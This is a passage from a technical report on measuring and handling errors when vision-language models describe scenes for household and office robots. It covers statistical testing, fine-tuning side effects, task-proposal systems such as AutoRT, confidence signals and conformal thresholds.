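Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time and a value of 18 or more about once in 45,000 tests, so it is a very unlikely explanation. The size of the loss is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22 points.

The tester should report both the 40 losses and the 10 gains, since the net loss alone doesn't show how many results changed. *Polytropos* (2026), which compares original photographs of 230 cultural objects with reconstructions, notes that the net change can be small even when the results for individual objects change. The 10 objects that the model named only from the wrist camera may also show where a closer view helps.

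Some results may also change because the model's answers vary between requests. This variation goes in both directions, so it adds to both counts without producing a consistent loss. Sending the same photograph twice shows how large the variation is.

The 15-point loss combines the effects of every difference between the two images, including angle, distance, resolution and blur. To separate these causes, the tester has to change them one at a time. Shrinking the photograph to the wrist camera's resolution shows how much of the loss comes from fewer pixels, and taking a second wrist frame with the arm stationary shows how much comes from motion. The tester also has to count objects outside the wrist camera's view separately.

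Objects the model invents don't fit into this table because they have no real object to pair with. The tester can instead compare how many objects the model invents when shown each scene's photograph with how many it invents when shown the wrist frame.

### How many frames are enough

A model that makes no errors of a certain kind during a test may still make some later. If there are no errors in n independent frames, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3/n. For example, a model that invents nothing in 300 independent frames could still invent something in up to about 1% of frames.

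Frames from the same scene aren't independent. If the model mistakes the pill bottle for a salt shaker in one frame, it will probably do so again a second later. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 0 if frames from one scene are no more alike than frames from different scenes, and 1 if every frame from a scene gives the same result. The number of independent frames that a test is worth is:

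effective frames = total frames / (1 + (frames per scene − 1) × correlation)

For 600 frames with 20 per scene and a correlation of 0.3 between frames from the same scene, the effective sample size is 600 / 6.7, or about 90. If the model makes no errors on the 600 frames, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3.3%, compared with 0.5% if the frames were independent. The table compares several ways of collecting frames, all with the same correlation.

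| Scenes | Frames per scene | Total frames | Effective frames | Upper bound with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 273 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 90 | 3.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |

Visiting more scenes helps far more than recording longer in each one. At this correlation, 30 scenes give at most as much information as 100 independent frames, however long the robot records. The developer can't estimate the correlation from a test with no errors, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from a more common error, such as missed objects.

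Language tests have the same problem when they include several questions about one text. Miller calculated margins of error for three language tests with and without accounting for this grouping. The correct margin, which accounts for it, was about three times as large on DROP, a reading test, and 1.1 and 1.9 times as large on the other two. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a test on robot images, that means reporting the number of scenes next to the number of frames.

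If the 200 objects came from only 20 scenes, McNemar's test would also overstate the certainty of the paired comparison. A simple solution is to draw many random samples of whole scenes, with repeats allowed, and calculate the loss in each sample. The spread of the results gives a more realistic margin of error.

Detecting a small loss takes many more objects than detecting a large one. If a quarter of the results change between cameras, as in the example, about 85 independent objects give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point loss. Detecting a 5-point loss with the same probability takes nearly 800.

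### How a test can flatter the model

Tests on tidy, staged scenes can miss whole types of error. The 2025 study by Tavella and colleagues used cropped pictures, which suited a study of naming. But the cropping meant that the model could not miss an object, and it left out neighbouring objects that might have caused the model to report one that wasn't there. A developer who copied this procedure would measure only naming errors.

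Questions that name the object have a similar effect, since a model may recognise an object when asked about it but leave it out when asked to list the objects in an image. If the proposer asks the model for an open-ended list, the test should too.

Using another model as the only judge is risky as well. The judge may accept the invented knife for the same reason that the first model reported it. It can also reject correct names. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for a judge's mistakes by first measuring them on a small set that people have labelled:

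share marked wrong = f + (t − f) × true error rate

Here t is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks wrong, and f is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong. If t is 90%, f is 5% and the judge marks 13.5% of all answers wrong, the true error rate is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10%.

This correction is only as accurate as the estimates of t and f. If people label 100 entries and find ten that are wrong, and the judge flags nine of those ten, t could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their test and show that a poor judge can be less useful than the small human-labelled set alone. The judge's error rates may also differ between cameras, so it needs separate checks on wrist-camera and head-camera frames. If there are only a few hundred frames, people can score them all and avoid these problems.

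### When to test again

A new model version, prompt or image setting needs another test, even if the provider describes the change as an improvement. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same saved frames and apply McNemar's test to the results, with the two versions in place of the two cameras.

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. To account for such variation, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model and sets in advance how large a change counts as negligible. A robot developer could, for example, decide beforehand to reject any update that might raise the share of missed objects by more than two percentage points.

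Failing to find a difference doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Suppose that on 200 independent objects, ten results improve and ten get worse. The net change is zero, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 4, so this test couldn't rule out a change that exceeds the two-point limit.

Changing the camera means collecting new test frames, because the saved ones show the old view. *WARP-VLA* (2026) notes that even small differences in how a wrist camera is mounted can change how the gripper and objects appear relative to each other. *Homeward* (2026) reports that robot control programs succeed much less often after someone bumps, remounts or replaces an external camera. Both papers study programs that move the arm, so they are indirect evidence about how well a model reads a scene, but they justify repeating a short test after any such change.

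The test set also needs new frames when the robot encounters new rooms, kinds of object or lighting. Over time, a fixed test set stops representing the robot's work, and developers adapt their prompts to it. Adding a few randomly chosen frames every month reduces both problems.

### What training on robot images can do

If a model makes too many errors, the developer can fine-tune it, or train it further, on images from robots. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6 on 10,000 to 50,000 of their Robo2VLM questions. They changed only the language part of the model, not the image encoder. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 80.2% on questions about whether the robot could reach an object, and from 47.7% to 68.0% on questions about whether it had completed its task.

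Other abilities improved less or not at all. The fine-tuned model scored 19.4% on identifying the direction from the gripper to an object, about the same as guessing. When fine-tuned on only 10,000 questions, the model did worse in some categories than it had before fine-tuning.

The large gains may partly reflect practice with the format. The training and test questions came from the same collection and used the same templates, so the model could learn which answers were common without learning to read the images better. The fine-tuned model also scored lower on reachability than Qwen2.5-VL-72B did without fine-tuning, so switching to a better model may be easier than fine-tuning an old one. None of the questions asked what an object was, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning reduces missed, misnamed or invented objects.

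Shi, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, worked on a problem closer to recognition. They adapted the open-vocabulary detector Detic to rooms where the lighting and layout changed. Nobody had to label the images:

1. The robot explores a room while the detector marks objects in each frame.
2. Software works out which marks in different frames belong to the same object.
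3. It averages the detector's predictions for that object, which smooths out occasional mistakes.
4. A copy of the detector trains on the averaged predictions, and the original gradually takes on what the copy has learned.

The researchers tested this in eight simulated rooms with five layouts each. Their measure, AP50, runs from 0 to 100 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the object's true box by at least half. The table shows averages over the eight rooms.

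| Test | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| The layout used for adaptation | 31.8 | 39.8 |
| The next layout, without further training | 31.8 | 38.2 |
| All layouts, after adapting to each in turn | 31.8 | 39.5 |

Most of the gain carried over to a new layout of the same room, and the detector kept what it had learned from earlier layouts. But adaptation can make a detector worse. On one set of images from a real building, four earlier adaptation methods scored 17.5 to 19.3, below the unadapted detector's 20.3. The new method scored 22.6.

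The researchers also tried the method on a real robot in a dimly lit laboratory. Detections rose from 54 to 117 for 120 labelled chairs, but only from 37 to 51 for 220 tables and from 16 to 22 for 100 toolboxes. They don't report false detections, so some of the extra detections may have been wrong.

This is indirect evidence about VLMs, because Detic marks objects rather than describing a scene. Also, if a model trained on its own predictions misidentifies the pill bottle as a salt shaker in every frame, averaging keeps the error and further training reinforces it. A developer would need some human labels to catch such errors.

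### Checking for losses elsewhere

Training a VLM for robot work can damage abilities it had before. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) shows that the damage depends heavily on the training data. Xiaomi trained Qwen3-VL-4B to control robot arms, once with a large collection of images and texts mixed in and once without.

| Test | Before | Robot actions plus images and texts | Robot actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
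| POPE (whether an object is present) | 89.7 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 78.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 76.8 | 59.2 | 0.0 |
| ERQA (reasoning about a robot's surroundings) | 40.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 |

Guessing scores well above zero on POPE, so a zero probably means the model no longer gave usable answers, not that it misread every image. The mixed training left the POPE score almost unchanged but lowered the text-reading score by six points. A developer who tested only object recognition could miss that drop, and the robot might be worse at reading a pill bottle's label.

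Mixing in general data doesn't always work. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) also found that training Qwen3-VL-4B on robot actions alone reduced its POPE score from 88.9% to almost zero, and that an equal mixture of robot data and general questions about images did not prevent a steep decline. Xiaomi used more than 80 million image-text samples, some of them made from robot recordings, which may help explain its better result. According to *Actions as Language* (2025), finding a good mixture takes many training runs and real-world tests.

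Robot training can weaken some visual skills more than others. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA-7B, a robot control model, with the VLM it was built from. OpenVLA-7B did much worse in nearly every area, especially on traffic signs, arrows and other symbols, but it recognised colours as well as the VLM did. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), robot training lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on a test of two-dimensional vision and by 5.0 points on its three-dimensional counterpart. Accuracy on general image questions fell early in training and later partly recovered, so developers should test the exact version they plan to use.

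Adapting a model to one camera can also affect its performance under other conditions. *VLA-Retain* (2026) trained robot control programs on new camera views. One program's success rate rose from 19.6% to 89.0% with those views but fell by an average of 4.6 points under other kinds of change. Another program's success rate rose from 55.2% to 94.5% with the new views and by 1.4 points under other kinds of change.

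Most of these models learned to produce movements, which is a bigger change than learning to describe robot images. Fine-tuning on descriptions alone may do less damage, but the developer still has to check for it. The test after training should include rooms that the training images didn't show, ordinary photographs, labels to read, and scenes where a usual object is missing. A model trained on hundreds of frames with a knife beside the chopping board may become more likely to report a knife that isn't there.

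One way to avoid the damage is to leave the VLM that reads the scene unchanged and train a separate model to move the arm. Yu and colleagues' system uses a version of this approach, keeping a frozen copy of the original VLM next to the copy that is trained to control the robot. The frozen copy keeps its original abilities but doesn't get better at reading the robot's images.

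## How far to trust a scene reading that feeds task proposals

What a robot should do with a doubtful reading depends on the rest of the system as well as on the error rate the developer measures in a local test. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented example, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. Over seven months, the system sent robots with one arm and a head camera, sometimes more than 20 at once, around four office buildings. They made about 77,000 attempts at tasks, which provided varied training data for other robots.

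### From image to task in AutoRT

Each attempt went through the same steps:

1. The robot drove to a place where its map showed objects.
2. A VLM described the camera image and listed five objects, for example soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge.
3. A language model received this text and a set of rules, and proposed tasks. The rules excluded sharp objects, anything heavier than a book and any task that needs two arms.
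4. A second language-model call, the filter, either rejected each task or assigned it to a simple picking program, a learned control program or a person operating the robot remotely.
5. The robot attempted one of the accepted tasks.

The filter's prompt contained only the rules, the ways of carrying out a task and the text of the proposals, without the image or the list of objects. The filter could reject "pick up a shadow" because the problem is clear from the wording, but it couldn't check whether a pen mentioned in a proposal was actually on the desk.

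Such a filter would reject any task involving the nonexistent knife on the kitchen counter's list, but only because knives are sharp. It would accept "put the salt shaker on the dining table", and the robot would then carry over the pill bottle that was listed as a salt shaker.

Ahn and colleagues judged all 259 tasks that the system proposed in 64 scenes and found 228 (88%) safe and feasible. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and 28 acceptable ones, so 93% of the remaining tasks were acceptable. Because there were only 31 unsuitable tasks, the filter's true rate of catching them could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. The 14 unsuitable tasks it let through were all meant for remote operation, and the human operators refused them.

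The filter did much better when the wording made the danger clear. The researchers staged scenes with sharp items, lifelike toy animals and people, and used a prompt that encouraged unsafe proposals. The filter rejected 34 of the 36 unsuitable tasks.

The paper lists invented objects, unfamiliar settings and motion blur as sources of failure, but doesn't say how many of the 31 unsuitable tasks came from a misread image. Even if all of them did, that would be only 12% of the proposals. Another experiment suggests that many bad tasks don't come from perception errors. When software paired random verbs with objects the VLM had seen, only 39 of 75 tasks were feasible, because it produced commands such as "open keyboard". When the language model proposed the tasks, 62 of 75 were feasible. However, none of these counts includes the tasks that AutoRT never proposed because the VLM missed an object.

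The VLMs in AutoRT are long out of date. AutoRT compared two of them by how varied the resulting tasks were, not by how accurate their object lists were, and an invented object could even raise the variety score.

AutoRT could also tolerate mistakes that a home robot could not. A failed attempt wasted little more than time. Staff removed dangerous objects beforehand, the robots paused when they met too much force, and a person kept them in sight unless a barrier surrounded them. The picking program did its own search for the named object and stopped if it found nothing. The 88% therefore isn't evidence that a robot can safely act on such proposals alone.

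### How errors add up over a list

If a model gets each object right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole list of n objects right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per object, nearly a quarter of five-object lists contain an error (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%).

| Each object right | 5 objects | 10 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
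| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The whole list doesn't have to be right for a single task. "Pick up the sponge" depends mainly on one entry, which has a 95% chance of being right. "Put the sponge in the mug" depends mainly on two, and the chance that both are right is about 90%. The whole list matters more when the robot plans a long sequence or has to clear the counter.

Errors in a blurred frame are correlated because the same blur affects every object. If a model names 99% of objects correctly in the nine frames in ten that are sharp, but only 59% in the blurred tenth, its average is still 95%. A list of five objects is then entirely correct 86% of the time, compared with 77% if errors were independent, but the errors are concentrated in a few very bad lists. At least three of the five entries are wrong in about 3% of frames, compared with 0.1% if errors were independent.

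In this example, rejecting the blurred frames would raise accuracy from 95% to 99% without changing the model. Asking the model again about a blurred frame would help much less, because the second answer would rely on the same poor image.

One error in an answer can also lead to others, because the words a model has already written make it more likely to name related objects. If it wrongly starts a list with "chopping board", it could go on to list a knife that isn't there, even when the picture is sharp.

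### What each error does to a proposal

An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but they have different effects on a robot.

| Error on the kitchen counter | Likely proposal | What happens next | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented knife | "Put the knife in the drawer" | The robot searches in vain or picks up something similar | A separate search for the knife before the arm moves |
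| Pill bottle misnamed as a salt shaker | "Put the salt shaker on the dining table" | The robot succeeds and the medicine ends up among the food | A view of the label, a barcode or a person |
| Missed peeler | None for the peeler, but perhaps "put the frying pan in the sink" | The peeler falls when the robot lifts the pan | Another view, or a direct question about what is touching the pan |

An invented object is often the easiest error to catch, because the robot eventually has to find it. The misnamed bottle is harder to catch because it exists, the robot can grasp it and the task looks sensible. Misnaming can also make a robot too cautious, as with the bolt that one model called a firearm.

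A missed object does little harm if it only means one fewer proposal. It matters more when the object affects another task or should have triggered a safety rule. For example, AutoRT's rule against sharp objects can't apply to a peeler that the VLM didn't list. When robots use their own proposals to collect training data, as in AutoRT, missed objects also bias that data towards things the VLM already recognises.

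### When the task and the scene disagree

The language model that plans the task can introduce errors even when the scene reading is correct. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,574 prompts from two household simulators. Each model received a task and a written list of objects, and had to state the goals the robot should achieve. The researchers created mismatches between the two by adding a mention of an absent object to the task, removing a needed object from the list, or replacing the list with one from an unrelated scene.

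The table shows what percentage of the objects in the models' goals were not on the list, for the harder of the two simulators.

| Model | Original prompt | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
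| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |

The models mostly ignored an irrelevant extra object, although Llama 3.3 did so less reliably. They did much worse when the task was impossible and the right answer was to produce no plan. Built-in reasoning didn't solve this. When the scene was unrelated to the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.0% with reasoning and 18.4% without it. All these models are now old, so the rates are out of date.

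Some plans used only listed objects and were still wrong. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, a model turned on the shower instead. Another model, asked to pick up an absent cat, noted that there was no cat and chose to pick up some clothes. Both of these plans would pass a check that every object in the plan is on the list.

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three smaller models feedback that named the absent objects. With an unrelated scene, the share of checks in which Llama 3 8B mentioned absent objects fell from 66% to 25% after the feedback, and Qwen 14B's share fell from 71% to 42%. The models still planned with some of the objects that the feedback had listed as missing.

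In a small test with simulated images, Gemma 3 12B repeated the absent object in 37% of cases when given only the image, 33% with only the written list and 24% with both. This supports sending the proposer the image as well as the list, which AutoRT did not do.

HEAL supplied tasks from outside, whereas AutoRT derives tasks from its own object list, so large mismatches should be rarer in AutoRT. They can still arise when a person gives the robot a command. If someone asks for the peeler and the list omits it, HEAL's standard would favour making no plan, but the better response is to look for the peeler. A planner that receives only text can't tell whether an object is absent or was overlooked.

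### How RADAR and FIND check their readings

*RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes tasks, carries them out, judges the results and puts the objects back. A VLM first lists the objects with their shapes, such as an oval lemon, and planning is limited to the objects on that list. The paper calls the list a "hard constraint" that keeps the robot to objects that are physically present, but it describes no independent check of the list, so an object the VLM invented would satisfy the constraint.

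The VLM also decides which objects to keep in the 3D data that guides the arm. In simulation, this selection raised the success rate from 0% to 100% for pushing a block and from 10% to 80% for putting a cup in a container. The arm therefore depends heavily on the VLM's reading of the scene, and if the VLM chooses the wrong object, the right one could be missing from that data.

RADAR checks whether a task succeeded only after the arm has moved. A language model turns the task into a question, such as whether the yellow ball is on the blue plate. A VLM answers from the final image, and another call converts the answer to true or false. This check can catch a dropped ball but is less likely to catch a misnamed pill bottle, because the question contains the same wrong name and the VLM may repeat the error.

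Wang and colleagues note that errors also compound when the robot does a task and then undoes it. If each part succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed about 81% of the time. After a failure, the robot takes a new image and plans again, which can correct a bad reading. RADAR's published success rates come from simulation, with ten attempts per task. For the real robot, the paper gives only examples, so it provides no error rate for real scene readings.

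In Fang, Li and colleagues' *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the FIND system has a VLM choose from a fixed library of eight tasks, which involve two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. FIND can't propose a task for any other object, so most objects the VLM hallucinates never become tasks for the robot. It also can't propose tasks for real objects outside the library, such as a peeler.

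The researchers tested five recent models on 100 real scenes for choosing feasible tasks and 100 pairs of images for judging success.

| Model | Correct task selection | Correct judgement of success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88% | 98% |

This is direct evidence from a robot's workspace, and it is encouraging for current models. But the task is much easier than describing an unknown counter, since the objects are few, familiar and known in advance. Even 96% accuracy would mean about 18 wrong choices in the 456 attempts of FIND's six-hour run. People had to rearrange the objects 30 times during that run, mostly because something had fallen into an awkward position.

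FIND judges success by comparing images taken from the same viewpoint before and after the attempt. The VLM can then look for a visible change, which a final image alone would not show. Like RADAR's, this check comes too late to prevent a harmful action.

### Whether confidence reveals the errors

A robot could check only the doubtful entries if the model reliably flagged them. The simplest method is to prompt the model for its confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared this stated confidence with the average probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four possible names, and six kinds of synthetic damage to the images.

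Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was 87% to 90% under every condition. In the darkest images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about chance level, but its confidence was still 87%.

In most conditions, internal probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With strong motion blur, internal probability scored 0.96 and stated confidence scored 0.57. In the darkest images, internal probability fell to 0.62, which was not clearly better than chance.

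These results rest on few errors, since the model got only about seven of the 100 blurred photographs wrong. The paper's main comparison on clean images (0.92 against 0.49) depends on a single wrong answer. Both models in the study are small, and one rarely gave a confidence. The failure in the dark is the clearest result, because it involved many errors and occurred in both models. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before the model reads it.

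Newer models may not fix the problem with stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B by changing parts of the model's written image description and reasoning. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed. Training meant to make the confidence more accurate made it slightly less responsive to such changes. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which describes that training, found that most of the confidently wrong answers came from nonexistent or misperceived visual details.

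Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test on real robot images in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. They used 34,912 frames from three moving robots and asked three open models whether each situation was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen's confidence was the most reliable of the three, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups, so how far confidence can be trusted depends on the model and the task. Because the models were judging whether a robot was about to hit someone, the results are only indirect evidence about how well they name objects such as bottles.

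### Signals inside the model

Other methods use the model's internal activity to find invented objects. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such detectors on descriptions that six open models wrote of 5,000 COCO photographs. It compared the detectors with a rule that uses only an object's position in the description, treating later objects as more doubtful.

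This rule had an average AUROC of 0.80, nearly as good as the best detector's 0.81. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small, uncertain ones later, so position is a good clue in ordinary descriptions. Two detectors that measure the model's attention relied almost entirely on position. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, they still worked nearly as well when a blank grey image replaced the photograph and the description stayed the same.

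Position stops being a useful clue when the order of the description changes. The two attention-based detectors fell almost to chance when the same model had to describe the smallest or least obvious things first. A robot developer might use such a prompt to avoid missing a peeler. Position also can't help as much in a list of five objects as in a long description.

The detectors that use internal activity had a clear advantage for objects the model still predicted when the image was blank, which suggests the surrounding text prompted those predictions. They had no clear advantage for errors that depended on the image. They may therefore be better at flagging the knife suggested by the chopping board than a white bottle mistaken for a salt shaker.

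Combining all the detectors with position raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89, so the signals contain different information. But the developer needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide, and must test the combination on robot frames. These methods also score only the objects a model mentions, so they can't detect the ones it missed.

### Why a conformal threshold can lose its guarantee

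Conformal prediction turns confidence scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed error rate. It needs a fixed list of possible names and some past images with correct labels. To include the right name at least 90% of the time, a developer with 99 labelled objects would:

1. Calculate a doubt score for each object, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its correct name.
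2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For each new object, keep every name with a doubt score at or below the threshold.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new object comes from the same conditions as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets.

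The robot can proceed if the set contains only "mug", but should check if it contains both "pill bottle" and "salt shaker". KnowNo, an earlier robot planner that *ENCP* (2026) describes, uses the size of such sets to decide when to ask a person for help.

The argument fails when the images change. Suppose a threshold set on sharp head-camera frames keeps every name with a probability of at least 30%. If blur on the wrist camera pushes the correct name below 30% for 40% of objects, the set of kept names contains the right one only 60% of the time. The method gives the robot no warning, because the threshold still reflects the old images.

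*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested an image classifier in 100 environments with different mixtures of images, with a target of 95%. The standard method missed the target in a significant number of environments, while an adaptive method met it in most. In robotics, *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally set failure detectors' thresholds under the original conditions, although robots then meet different ones.

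Corrections exist, but they need information that a developer may not have. *ENCP* describes one method that gives more weight to past images that resemble the new ones. This requires knowing how much more common each kind of image is in the new setting. The method can't help with a kind of image that the old data didn't contain.

Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average over all objects. If 5% of the objects are pill bottles, the sets could include the right name for 93% of everything else and only 40% of the pill bottles, and still reach 90% overall. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) examined this gap in CLIP and two similar families of models. Checks on the original images missed the failures that appeared when the images changed.

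A developer who uses a conformal threshold should therefore set it separately for each camera, test it separately on the objects that matter most, and set it again when conditions change. Even then, the threshold covers only objects that the system has detected.

### Which readings to act on

How certain a robot needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the point that a slightly uncertain action may be worth trying if the robot can undo it, but not if it is irreversible. If a check would reliably reveal the error, it is worthwhile when:

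chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a local test finds a 5% error rate for sponges in sharp frames, and undoing a mistake takes a minute. Acting immediately would then mean spending an average of three seconds per attempt undoing mistakes, so taking ten seconds to look again isn't worthwhile. A mistake with a bottle that might contain medicine could do so much more harm that asking a person is almost always worth the interruption.

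| Reading | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A large, common object in a sharp frame, for a task that is easy to undo | Use the reading as it stands |
| A small, blurred or partly hidden object, or one that the surroundings strongly suggest | Take a second look before proposing a task |
| A medicine, a chemical, or one of several similar containers | Read a barcode or ask a person |
| A claim that something is absent | Search from several views, and don't let safety depend on the answer |

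The local test should set the boundary between "large" and "small". Since the model's confidence is a weak guide, the robot's software can attach its own information to each entry, such as the object's width in pixels and the camera's speed. AutoRT's list gave only the names of five objects, so the language model could not distinguish a clearly visible sponge from a guessed one.

A second look should provide new evidence, such as a closer or steadier picture or a view from another side. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also suggests a limited physical test or a question to a person, but warns that each has drawbacks and risks. Pushing an unidentified bottle to see its label could knock it over. If a robot asks about every mug, people may start saying yes without looking.

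### What a single frame cannot settle

A frame can provide good evidence that a mug is present, but much weaker evidence that a knife is absent. The knife might be under a towel, inside the pan or just outside the picture. Even if it is in plain view, the model may leave it out.

A model's failure to list an object is weak evidence that the object is absent. Suppose that half of all kitchen counters have a knife in view, that the model lists half of the visible knives, and that it invents a knife on 5% of the counters without one. Among 200 counters, the model would miss the knife on 50 and correctly list none on 95. When it lists no knife, the chance that one is there is therefore 50 out of 145, or 34%.

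Asking the model directly about a knife helps. With 85% recall and a 15% false-positive rate, similar to Qwen3-VL-8B's results on POPE's co-occurrence questions, a "no" still leaves a 15% chance that there is a knife if half the scenes contain one. A robot searching for one object can ask about it, but it can't ask about every object that might make a task dangerous. A long checklist would also produce many false alarms, because most of the objects on it would be absent from any given scene.

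The robot can reduce the risk by viewing the whole counter from several sides and looking behind large objects. It should also avoid proposals that are safe only if the list is complete, such as "sweep everything into the bin", or "switch on the hob" when a cloth might be lying on it. "Pick up the sponge" is still safe if the robot has missed a peeler at the other end of the counter.

One picture can't show whether a clear liquid is water or ethanol, whether a pan is hot or whether a closed box is empty. A model may still give a plausible answer, so the proposer should get facts like these from a sensor, a reliable record or a person.

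The same problem applies to detecting people. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. This requires the model both to notice anyone who is there and to be right when it reports that nobody is. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that person detection is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A robot that could injure someone needs a separate safety system that can stop it whatever the VLM reports.

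### The limits that Google sets

Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July to test how robot models deal with safety and uncertainty. According to Hansen and Xu, the test covers enforcing safety limits, judging whether a task is physically possible and asking a person for clarification. A proposer needs these abilities when a scene reading is doubtful. A good score would not show that the model detects every doubtful reading, since a model that confidently misnames a bottle is unlikely to ask for clarification.

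The model card for ER 2 sets stricter limits than the release announcement might suggest. Google DeepMind requires users to exercise discretion before using the model in production, commercial or public settings. It also bans safety-critical work in healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety procedures are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Sorting plastic toys behind a barrier would probably still be allowed.
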